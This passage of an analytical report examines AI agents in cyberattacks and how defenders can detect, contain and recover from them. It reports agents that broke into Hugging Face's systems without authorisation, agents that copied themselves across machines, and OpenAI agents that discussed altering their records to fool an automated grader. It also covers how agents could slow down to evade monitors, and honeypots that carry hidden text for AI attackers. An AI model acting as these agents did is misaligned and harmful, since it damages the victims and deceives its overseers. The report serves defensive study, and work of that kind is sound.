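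Victims may notice sooner than owners do. Google says that current tools "trade stealth for velocity", and the Hugging Face case fits this description. The 17,600 recovered actions averaged about one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. That much activity gave Hugging Face's monitoring plenty to detect, and the company stopped it within days. A small firm without such monitoring might not have noticed until its data appeared for sale.

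The trade-off may not last. METR found that when OpenAI's agents discussed altering their records, they always had the automated grader in mind, never human investigators. The agents were easy to notice at least partly because they had no reason to hide from people. An agent that had a reason, whether its own or one given by an operator, could slow down to avoid detection. Operation Snowball lasted two weeks, which suggests that attackers can already stay in place much longer than the Hugging Face agents did.

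### No confirmed self-sustaining agent

No rogue agent has been publicly confirmed to have kept itself running and set up new copies without human help. The Hugging Face agents came closest to this in how they worked together and broke into new systems, and OpenAI calls them the first known "automated agent collective" to attack without authorisation. Nobody controlled them for several days, but they never left the hardware that OpenAI paid for, and each had a fixed budget. Mythos 5 came closest to acquiring resources for itself, but it could not pay for a phone number.

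This absence makes it fairly safe to conclude that no replicator has spread to a million machines in a week, since that would be very hard to miss, but a few hundred copies on neglected servers could easily escape notice. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it could tell that an AI system was responsible but not which model the system used or who had started it. A victim with fewer specialists might have attributed the break-in to a human hacker.

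Known cases also come disproportionately from companies that keep transcripts and choose to publish what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records, but Anthropic's first search still missed an incident. Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models running on stolen or rented hardware, although a weight-based replicator would use those models. Companies may also keep quiet about embarrassing incidents. METR acknowledges that it considered this while editing its report, because it did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators.

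Suppose someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a small population of rogue agents was already active. If investigators had a 90 per cent chance of finding and announcing such a population, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 1 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the true detection rate, but for small populations on unmonitored devices, 20 per cent seems more realistic than 90.

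Publicity can also exaggerate AI's part in attacks, because journalists and security companies have good reason to emphasise any role it played. A list of AI incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often AI is involved in attacks overall. The cases show that agents can enter real systems quickly, cooperate in large numbers and go undetected by their owners for days or months, but not how often this happens.

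## Whether defenders repair systems as fast as attackers weaken them

The gradual-erosion view depends on attackers weakening systems faster than defenders repair them. A list of break-ins can't show whether this is happening, because owners may have repaired more systems in the same months. AI speeds up both attacks and repairs, since a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software.

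### The stock of exploitable systems

An opening is a weakness in a particular machine or account that an attacker could use today, such as an unpatched flaw or a factory password. The stock is the number of openings at any moment. It grows when attackers learn of a flaw in software already in use, or when people connect insecure devices. It shrinks when owners install patches, change passwords or throw away old devices. If security is eroding, the stock keeps rising for months or years.

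When the number of unrepaired security holes in a firm's systems is steady, it equals the number of new holes per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each stays open. A firm that gets 10 new holes a week and repairs each after six weeks has 60 open. If the number of new holes doubles to 20 a week, the firm has to repair each in three weeks to stay at 60.

The stock largely sets N in the growth equation, the number of machines an agent can get into. It doesn't include intruders who are already inside, and a patch may not remove them. In September 2026 Citrix fixed two flaws in its NetScaler products that attackers were already using. Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant advised customers to look for intruders before patching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

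### One search for flaws, two organisations

Suppose a bank and a clinic run the same program. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In an ordinary year, attackers discover 12 flaws in it and use each one secretly for 100 days before the maker notices and publishes a patch. The bank installs each patch after 4 days and the clinic after 45. If one flaw open to attack for one day counts as one flaw-day, the bank has 12 × 104 = 1,248 flaw-days a year and the clinic has 12 × 145 = 1,740.

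The maker then uses AI to search the program for flaws. It finds all 12 flaws before the attackers do, along with 108 they would never have found, and publishes 120 patches. Attackers study each patch and have a working attack five days after its release. The bank has always installed the patch by then, but the clinic remains vulnerable for another 40 days each time.

| | Installs patches after | Flaw-days a year before the AI search | Flaw-days a year after it |
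|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4 days | 1,248 | 0 |
| Clinic | 45 days | 1,740 | 4,800 |

The bank and the clinic differ only in how quickly they patch, yet the same search makes the bank safer and the clinic almost three times as exposed. With these numbers, the search makes an organisation safer if it patches within about 17 days.

The clinic's calculated loss is also based on attackers turning all 120 patches into attacks. If they used only 12, the clinic would have 480 flaw-days and would gain too. It is worse off only if they use 44 or more.

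### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

Researchers and software makers record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry has a CVE number. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new entries in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The researchers saw attackers use about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year.

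Even so, Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Flaws that Google rates as high risk account for all of that growth. Attackers used 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the eight months to August, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. The rate for all other flaws stayed at about eight a month. If Google rates a flaw higher because attackers use it, the comparison is partly circular.

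Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that zero-days averaged eight a month in 2025 and reached 22 in August 2026. But the average for January to August 2026 was 11, so the other seven months averaged about nine. August might be the start of a trend or just a bad month. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's caution that with so few cases, a single campaign can change the monthly figure.

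In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found less change. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months, while disclosures rose by 45 per cent. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, he could confirm attacks on 14, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for flaws in general.

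Garrity's data end in June, before the jump that Google saw in August, so the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. They also measure different things. VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws in six months, many more than Google listed in eight. Attackers tried 61 of VulnCheck's listed flaws on machines it deliberately leaves vulnerable to attract them, and only 12 of those 61 had reached the official list kept by the US agency CISA. Any single total is therefore likely to be too low, and a trend within one series is more informative than a comparison between two series.

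### How quickly attackers and owners act

The security firm Rapid7 found that attacks on serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 began an average of three days after disclosure, and that 71 per cent of the exploitation it tracked started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck found a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The figures probably differ because Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that had just come under attack, while VulnCheck included many older and more obscure ones. Both can be right, because attackers exploit the flaws they most want within days and take months or years to exploit others.

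Individual cases fit the shorter figure. Broadcom patched a flaw in its VMware vCenter software on 29 July 2026, and attackers had begun mass exploitation by 3 August, according to Veracode (2026). An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. The automated pipeline that Google discovered could shorten these delays further. It compares a program's code before and after a patch, identifies what the patch fixed, and writes and launches an attack without human involvement.

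Owners take much longer to patch flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before, and had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for such flaws and 107 for flaws with no known attacks (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). The medians may differ partly because Verizon counts from when an organisation detects a flaw and Moody's counts from when the flaw is disclosed.

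According to Verizon figures reported in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median number of known exploited flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If each of the 11 flaws stayed open for 32 days, an organisation had about one open at any time in 2024. With 16 flaws open for 43 days each, it had almost two in 2025. By this estimate, the typical organisation's stock of the most dangerous open flaws nearly doubled in a year. The estimate is crude because it multiplies two medians. It also leaves out flaws that nobody fixed, and including them would make the stock larger.

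The recent surge in AI-assisted discovery can't have caused this increase, because Verizon's data end in October 2025. Moody's used data from February 2026 and warned that patching times may have changed since. These figures suggest that defenders were already falling behind before disclosures doubled, but they don't show whether defenders have fallen behind faster since then.

A small share of neglected flaws can make up most of a firm's open flaws. The security firm Detectify found that 86 to 97 per cent of open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Firms could have figures like these even if they fix most flaws quickly. If a firm got 100 new flaws a month, fixed 90 of them within a week and never fixed the other ten, about 87 per cent of its open flaws would be more than 90 days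 old after three years.

### What counts of disclosed flaws can and can't show

A rising count of disclosures mainly shows that people are looking harder and have better tools. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Epoch attributes some of the increase to easier discovery and thinks growing interest in finding bugs may explain part of it. Many of the flaws that Mythos found had been in the software for 10 to 15 years, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), so the software was no weaker in July than in January. However, attackers can use what is now known about the flaws until owners patch them.

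The counts are also too high in some places and too low in others. Automated procedures can add entries that pose no real threat. Google counted about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel but saw no zero-day attacks among them, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026). Cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser before release. Flaws that Mozilla fixed before release never added to the stock on users' machines, although they would make a list of discoveries look worse.

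The catalogue also leaves out some weaknesses an agent could use, such as weak passwords and badly set permissions. Verizon found that organisations took almost eight months to fix half of these in their suppliers' cloud accounts. The Toronto worm succeeded slightly more often against weaknesses of this kind than against catalogued flaws.

The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to harm than the number of disclosed ones, but it doesn't show how many machines attackers entered through each flaw, and it leaves out attacks nobody has noticed. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days might mean AI isn't yet good at finding important new flaws, or that spies and brokers are finding many and keeping them secret. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws.

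### AI-assisted discovery and repair

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos before attackers had anything comparable. Its partners include Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. Moody's cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. If that held for Mythos, defenders' head start would have run out between August and November. Before then, defenders had to find each flaw, check it, write a patch and get system owners to install it.

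Finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in open-source software, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of these and marked 217 as fixed. In early September, the totals had been 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, as Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In two months, the totals had grown by almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

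That comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings, which it blamed on a shortage of people to validate them. A fairer comparison uses the 5,276 ledger entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of those, which is still very little after seven months.

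Outsiders can see only part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading. It points out that the ledger omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. These may well be the project's most useful results, since those companies can write patches and send them to customers themselves, but nobody outside can check this.

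Less evidence is available about Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for finding and researching flaws. In published work, outsiders have mainly checked Glasswing, partly because Anthropic keeps a public ledger.

Some companies are trying to speed up repair. Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers to find flaws in open-source software and distribute tested patches, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). Chainguard, a smaller company, has committed 100 engineers and hopes to look after programs that have no active maintainer. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) speculated that organisations could use AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker. They noted that customers might then introduce faulty or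 incompatible patches.

Even official patches can break systems, so owners have good reasons to test them before installing them. Microsoft's April 2026 update could send some Windows servers into a loop of restarts, and the company had to issue emergency fixes. A hospital that installed the update at once could have lost the server that handles staff logins. Because testing takes time, AI that writes patches faster won't necessarily reduce the number of vulnerable systems as quickly.

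### Organisations that lag behind

Organisations that patch slowly are often ones that other people depend on. The March 2026 HACCA report predicts that AI will favour attackers in the short term but may help defenders in the long run. Its main concern is small utilities and hospitals, where the attackers' short-term advantage could be dramatic.

One reason is that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools better than defenders can. If an attacker's agent fails against 19 clinics and gets into the twentieth, its operator still profits, but a clinic will switch off a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down the patient records system one time in 20.

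Many small organisations have relied on not being worth attacking. Suppose a break-in costs a gang $5,000 in skilled labour and a small water company would pay $3,000 to get its files back. The gang leaves the company alone, however bad its security is. If AI cuts the cost to $500, attacking the company becomes profitable. Moody's expects small and mid-sized companies to become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper. Harm to these organisations could therefore rise quickly even if their systems had no more vulnerabilities than before.

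If banks and software companies halve their security weaknesses while clinics and water companies double theirs, the total might fall even as the services people most need become easier to break into.

### The cost of checking

Defenders also lose time checking worthless reports. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Security teams had to check each one because any of them might have worked. If there were 300 and each took 20 minutes to test, that would be 100 hours of skilled work.

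Honest efforts can create the same burden. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but of low severity. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk and who must therefore do much of the checking.

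Many defenders are unpaid. The OpenJS Foundation's security volunteers, who handle reports about JavaScript software, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency arose during the break, and they published a record number of flaws in September despite working only half the month. They took the break partly so they could keep going in the long term. If enough of them left for good, repairs would slow even if attackers did nothing new.

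### Knowing whether AI was involved

It is often hard to tell whether AI played a part in an incident. AI was an operational component in 8 per cent of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, while Verizon's figure for break-ins that used software flaws was 32 per cent. Verizon drew on data from Anthropic about misuse of Claude, which probably explains much of the difference.

People can misjudge whether an outage was even an attack. The US homeland security secretary passed on a theory that superintelligence was behind the November 2026 outages, but IBTimes UK reported that investigations pointed to technical faults. Yet Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) later said that JPMorgan Chase had suffered a cyberattack in mid-November, apparently referring to trouble the bank had attributed to a software bug. A count of attacks based on news articles could have included that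 incident.

The opposite mistake, treating an attack as an ordinary fault, is probably more common at small organisations. If a pump controller at a rural water company stops responding, the technician may restart it and record a fault, and nobody will learn whether an intruder caused it.

The stock measure avoids most of this problem because an unpatched server is vulnerable whether a person, an AI agent or nobody is trying to exploit it.

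### Signs of real erosion

The most direct evidence of erosion would come from scanning the same organisations and households in the same way every quarter and counting how many of their systems have a flaw that attackers are known to use. A rise lasting a year or more would be strong evidence of erosion. The results should be reported separately for hospitals, utilities, banks and households, since security can worsen in one group while it improves in another.

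Researchers should compare patching times with attack times for the same flaws. If attackers need three days to exploit a flaw and owners take 43 to patch it, the flaw is open to attack for about 40 days. If that gap is shrinking, security could be improving even in a year with a record number of disclosed flaws. Researchers should also report the share of flaws that owners never fix, because the median patching time can improve while the number of unfixed flaws keeps growing.

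If a growing share of organisations suffered a second break-in within, say, 90 days of a clean-up, that would be further evidence that stolen passwords or missed security holes were outlasting repairs, as expected under the erosion view. A rise in first-time victims alone could just be due to more criminals being at work.

If defenders began to run out of flaws to find, that would be evidence against erosion. The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, a second team finds 80, and 40 of these are the same. The second team found 40 per cent of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about 40 per cent of all the flaws, which suggests a total of around 200. If the teams had only four flaws in common, the estimate would be 2,000.

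Some evidence hints at such overlap. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,654 in November. But people who use the same model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the number left to find look smaller than it is. Attackers can also find flaws that two defenders can find separately, and OpenSSH's developers have responded by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up.

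## What each view implies for detection and defence

People who hold the four views all want hospitals to patch faster, but they would spend money on different things first. Those who fear a takeover within hours would buy a system that disconnects infected machines automatically, while those who expect slow erosion would pay internet providers to remove infections from their customers' televisions and cameras.

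The March 2026 HACCA report sorts countermeasures into four layers. "Delay" means slowing the spread of dangerous abilities, for example by guarding model weights. "Defend" means hardening likely targets, "detect" means noticing agents at work, and "disrupt" means cutting off an agent's computing power, money or network connections. According to the report, no single measure is likely to stop a sophisticated agent, and many of the proposals are still theoretical.

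### Stopping an outbreak within minutes

A defence against sudden compromise has to work before anyone can write and install a patch. During the Code Red outbreak of 2001, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) therefore studied containment, which blocks traffic between infected and healthy machines.

"Internet Quarantine" simulated two ways to contain a worm. With an address blacklist, every network refuses traffic from machines known to be infected. A content filter blocks any message that contains a recognisable piece of the worm, whoever sends it. The simulated worm resembled Code Red and could infect 360,000 machines. To keep infections below 1 per cent of those machines for 24 hours, the blacklist had to react within 20 minutes and the filter within two hours, even with the whole internet taking part.

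Defenders have less time with a blacklist than with a filter rule because they must add each infected machine before it infects another. For an agent that doubled once a day, that deadline would be about 1.4 days. One filter rule covers every copy, so defenders only need it before the outbreak gets large. If two million machines were vulnerable, an agent that doubled daily would take two weeks to infect 1 per cent of them. The agent in Palisade's simulator, which doubled every 53 minutes, would take less than 13 hours.

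A filter works only if the copies share a recognisable feature. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a worm could need a separate rule for every copy if it keeps changing its code. The filter would then be no better than a blacklist. AI agents can rewrite their files and encrypt what they send, so defenders should probably plan to respond within the shorter time that a blacklist allows.

Containment also depends on which networks filter traffic. When three quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic, the simulated worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through those providers. But against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted, because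 the worm still spread through the few routes they didn't cover.

Large providers can't help when an agent moves between two laptops in the same office. Segmentation is meant to limit this movement by dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. Splitting a network of 1,000 machines into 20 closed segments of 50 reduces the number of machines one infected laptop can attack from 999 to 49. But offices need exceptions for shared servers and printers, and every exception gives an agent a possible route between segments.

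Another option is to limit how quickly each machine can contact machines it hasn't contacted before. Moore and colleagues report that this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, although its growth would still be exponential. The limit would do less against an agent that studies a few targets carefully, since such an agent makes few new connections.

### The price of automatic isolation

Suppose an internet provider monitors a million devices and automatically disconnects any that look infected. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of healthy devices each day, it cuts off 1,000 of them a day. Over a year, each healthy device has about a 31 per cent chance of losing its connection at least once. If support staff need 15 minutes to restore each one, the provider needs about 31 people working eight-hour shifts each day to reconnect them.

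If 100 of the million devices are infected in a quiet week and the system catches 95 of them, more than nine in ten of the devices it disconnects will be healthy. During an outbreak with 50,000 infected devices, 98 per cent of the devices the same system disconnects would be infected. It therefore makes sense for the system to only alert staff in normal weeks and to disconnect devices by itself once an outbreak has started.

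Requiring a second test to agree before disconnecting a device would reduce the wrongly disconnected devices to about one a day, if the second test also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and made its mistakes independently of the first. The system would then catch about 90 of the 100 infected devices instead of 95. But the mistakes would not be independent if both tests looked for large downloads, because an update to a popular game would trigger false alarms in both.

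Whether faster isolation is worth this drawback depends on how quickly the agent spreads. If staff take two hours to approve each disconnection, an agent that doubles every 53 minutes grows almost fivefold in that time, while one that doubles daily grows by about 6 per cent. Automatic isolation is therefore worthwhile for people who expect sudden compromise but not for those who expect erosion. Attackers could also abuse automatic isolation by making healthy machines look infected, so a hospital should exempt the machines that keep patients alive and protect them in other ways.

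### Backups and emergency powers

Containment may fail, so under the sudden-compromise view, defenders also need backups that an agent can't reach. *The Phoenix Recovery System* (Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2003) discusses how to recover from an "Internet catastrophe", in which a worm destroys data on a significant share of the world's connected computers. It proposes that computers running different software store copies of one another's data. This works well against a worm that uses one flaw, but an agent that can exploit several kinds of software might destroy both the original data and its copies.

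An offline backup avoids that problem. When NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped the servers that controlled the company's logins. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, one copy of their data survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it, and staff used that copy to rebuild the network. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a backup disconnected, under accounts that its everyday administrators and agents can't use. It should also practise restoring the backup, since one that takes three weeks to restore won't help much if payroll is due within days.

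Governments would need powers agreed in advance, because nobody can write a good law during an outbreak. Colgan and colleagues found that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity. The HACCA report suggests escalating responses. On early signs, a cloud provider could suspend a login or slow down the processors involved. With strong evidence of a major threat, staff could physically cut a data centre's power, cooling or network connection. Physical controls are safer because an agent skilled at hacking might sabotage digital ones.

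In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer examined temporary shutdowns of large parts of the internet and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down rogue agents. To cause a shutdown, a government could, for instance, press the largest providers to stop announcing the routes other networks use to reach them. Companies and governments in many countries would have to cooperate, and the shutdown would also cut off people who depend on the internet for medical care or pay. These options are for a desperate situation, and they seem unlikely to be ready within hours.

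A more modest precedent dates from 2021, when the US Justice Department used a court warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers without first asking each owner. Officials knew exactly which malware to look for, so the operation is better evidence that governments can help with a clean-up than that they could stop an unfamiliar agent overnight.

States that build their own hacking agents could also give them an off switch, though an enemy who discovers the switch can use it too. The HACCA report still advises designing automatic shutdowns to err on the side of stopping the agent, because losing control of it is much worse than a failed mission.

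### Cleaning up neglected devices

On the gradual-erosion view, most security spending should go to ordinary maintenance. The HACCA report describes a possible outcome in which rogue agents become "roaches of the internet", a permanent nuisance that constant pressure keeps from growing.

Internet providers can apply some of this pressure. In 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that they quarantine infected computers, then clean and update them before letting them back online (Schneier on Security, *Internet Quarantines*, 2010). Some private networks already did this. Engadget reports that quarantines were very effective against Mirai, and researchers have measured the effect.

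Orçun Çetin and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran a randomised trial with 220 customers of one internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. When the provider quarantined and notified customers, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone made no observable difference compared with doing nothing. But in the groups that received no notice, 58 to 74 per cent of infections also disappeared in the same period.

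If quarantined customers clean their devices at a steady rate, 92 per cent in 14 days means that an infection lasts about 5.5 days on average. That is short enough to stop an agent that takes four days or longer to double. Without quarantine, infections would last 10 to 16 days, and an agent that doubled once a week could probably keep growing. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, so quarantine could determine whether such an agent spreads.

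Results may well be worse with AI agents. The time before the provider notices an infection also counts, and restarting a device removed Mirai but might not remove an agent that saves itself to disk. But only 5 per cent of customers who removed Mirai were reinfected in the next five months, although similar devices in the researchers' laboratory were reinfected within minutes. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. If reinfection is as rare with agents, clean-up is more worthwhile than the usual account of instant reinfection suggests.

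Cost is also a problem, because the provider pays for the support calls while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the infected camera would otherwise have attacked. Many providers would probably do it only if they received public money or the law required it.

Device standards reduce the number of machines that need cleaning. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose rules took effect in April 2024, bans easily guessable default passwords on connected consumer products. Mirai spread by trying such passwords, so the ban closes a route that attackers have used. The ban doesn't address flaws in a device's software. Manufacturers must state how long they will provide security updates, but they can choose a short period. TechRadar lists automatic updates and longer support among other standards that could help.

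Standards also take effect slowly. If cameras last eight years and people replace them at a steady rate, half of those in use in 2024 will still be working in 2028. And a British ban does little to protect British hospitals from attacks by devices in other countries.

Expiring credentials work much faster. The firm in the earlier example loses ten access keys a month and has about 120 working stolen ones by the end of the year. If each key expires after 30 days and thieves steal keys at random points in that period, only about five stolen keys will work at any time. The main difficulty is adapting old software built to use the same password for years. An agent still on the network could steal the new keys, so the firm also has to remove the agent.

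### Noticing a replicator

All this depends on noticing the infection. A weight-based replicator has to move or download a large file, and TechRadar reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off between speed and stealth. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second can send an 18-gigabyte model in two hours. If the agent limits itself to one megabit a second to avoid attention, the transfer takes 40 hours. Monitoring can therefore slow an agent's growth even if it never detects a copy.

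Running the model also leaves traces. The owner of a graphics processor could look for heavy use when no work is scheduled. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thought that Palisade's results might look far less alarming on a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring". That seems likely for large companies, but a large transfer would stand out less in households, which download films and games of many gigabytes, and few people monitor their home devices.

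File size doesn't help detect an API-based replicator, but the model provider can look for many accounts that behave alike. For other agents, the HACCA report suggests looking at sequences of actions, such as how an intruder responds to a failure or checks that a login has worked. Nobody yet knows whether such patterns will reliably distinguish an AI agent from a person, or whether they will still do so as agents improve.

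Decoys may be more useful. A honeypot is a machine that exists only to attract intruders, so any activity on it is suspicious. Some researchers have added hidden text to honeypots. An AI agent may obey this text but ordinary malware ignores it, which helps to tell the two apart. In tests by Singer and colleagues, described in *Perry*, AI attackers used about 90 per cent of their commands on decoys. More capable agents might recognise decoys, but checking whether each machine is real would still slow them down.

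### Preparing for a slow build-up to break

People who expect a long build-up would fund searches for access that nobody is using yet. One cheap method is to leave fake passwords among real ones, since no honest user would try them. If one password in ten is fake and an agent tries one at random on each of ten machines, it has about a 65 per cent chance of setting off an alarm.

A dormant agent, however, may not try any passwords. Expiring credentials help here too, because the agent loses its access unless it returns to renew it, and each return gives defenders another chance to notice the agent. Backups need more care under this view than under the others. If an agent has been in place for six months, last week's backup probably contains it, so the owner needs older copies of the data and clean copies of the software.

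This view also suggests raising the alert when a much stronger open-weight model is about to appear. Before the release, a public institute could install the model in captured agents on a closed test network. If the agents became much better at breaking in, the institute could warn hospitals and internet providers. These might then switch on automatic isolation and put more staff on duty for two weeks, accepting more false alarms because the risk would be higher. The alert should depend on a measured jump in ability, since new models appear so often that an alert for every release would never end.

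For models behind an API, a developer can give defenders a head start. The HACCA report describes differential access, in which the developer promotes harmless abilities widely, checks users before giving them riskier ones, and restricts the most dangerous to vetted defenders. This could have helped Hugging Face, whose staff could not get commercial models to analyse the attack on the company. The scheme fails if somebody steals the weights, so the developer must guard those too. A limit on uploads is one of the simpler protections. If a thief can copy only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing a one-terabyte model takes 100 days.

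### Self-replication in developers' safety frameworks

A company's safety framework could also provide a warning. Several AI developers have published frameworks that set out which abilities would lead them to add safeguards. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, called for stronger protection if a model showed early signs of autonomous self-replication, defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a set of test tasks. This definition could miss a model that had the ability if Anthropic's tests failed to bring it out.

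The largest American developers have since moved away from this trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the abilities it formally tracks to a list of research areas. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework removed its 2024 threshold for models that could pay for and run copies of themselves. The website Live in the Future reports that Anthropic's February 2026 framework dropped self-replication entirely, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treated it as a safety trigger when Palisade published its results in May.

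Some researchers still treat self-replication as a separate danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists it as one of seven areas of critical risk, along with others such as hacking and deception.

A reasonable argument for removing the threshold is that an agent that spreads by breaking into computers must be good at hacking, and companies still have thresholds for that. But an agent could spread using factory passwords or rented servers without being an exceptional hacker. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, is much weaker at hacking than the best models, yet it copied itself across three rented machines with easily exploited flaws.

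Even if Anthropic or OpenAI restored the threshold, a larger gap would remain. The models that can already copy themselves are open-weight, and an American company's framework doesn't apply to a model that Alibaba or Zhipu publishes. Warning of replication would therefore require someone to test every important open-weight model, whoever made it.

### Raising the cost for human attackers

If people remain the main danger, defenders should spend first on patching and then on catching criminals. AI is already good at the early stages of patching. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 68 per cent, at an average cost of $152 per task.

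The contest didn't require anyone to install the patches on a working hospital's computers. Owners take weeks to install patches for flaws that attackers can exploit within days, so another tool for finding flaws may help a clinic less than weekly visits from a technician. The HACCA report recommends public or charitable funding for tools that list an organisation's machines, choose the most urgent patches and test whether they will break anything. Small organisations need these tools but can't pay enough for companies to make them.

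Automated security tests could also become affordable for such organisations. XBOW, a company that sells them, reported in 2024 that its system matched an experienced tester on about 100 challenges and took 28 minutes, while the tester took 40 hours. This was the company's own benchmark. A clinic would also still need someone to fix whatever the system found.

Police can make attacks riskier by following money and accounts. Cloud companies mostly check whether a customer can pay, so stricter identity checks would make it harder for a gang to rent computers under false names. Police can sometimes find hidden servers too. Levine, who has studied the anonymity network Tor, estimated that an investigator spending about $80,000 a month would have a 90 per cent chance of locating a particular hidden server within a month. The expense might be worthwhile for a major gang, but not for each of a thousand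 rogue copies.

Arresting a suspect may not stop a self-propagating agent, so police should also seize its infrastructure and share what they find with the people removing the agent.

### Where the measures compete

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each measure would help if one view turned out to be right.

| Measure | Sudden compromise | Gradual erosion | Build-up, then break | Human attackers | What it competes for |
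|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented networks | High | Some | High | High | Technicians' time |
| Offline backups | High | Some | High | High | Storage and practice time |
| Expiring credentials | Some | High | High | High | Work on old software |
| Faster patching | Some | High | Some | High | Time when systems must be offline |
| Automatic isolation | High | Little | Some | Some | Authority to disconnect healthy machines |
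| Emergency shutdown powers | High | Little | Some | Little | Legal authority and public trust |
| Quarantine by internet providers | Little | High | Some | Some | Support staff |
| Device standards | Little | High | Some | Some | Manufacturers' money |
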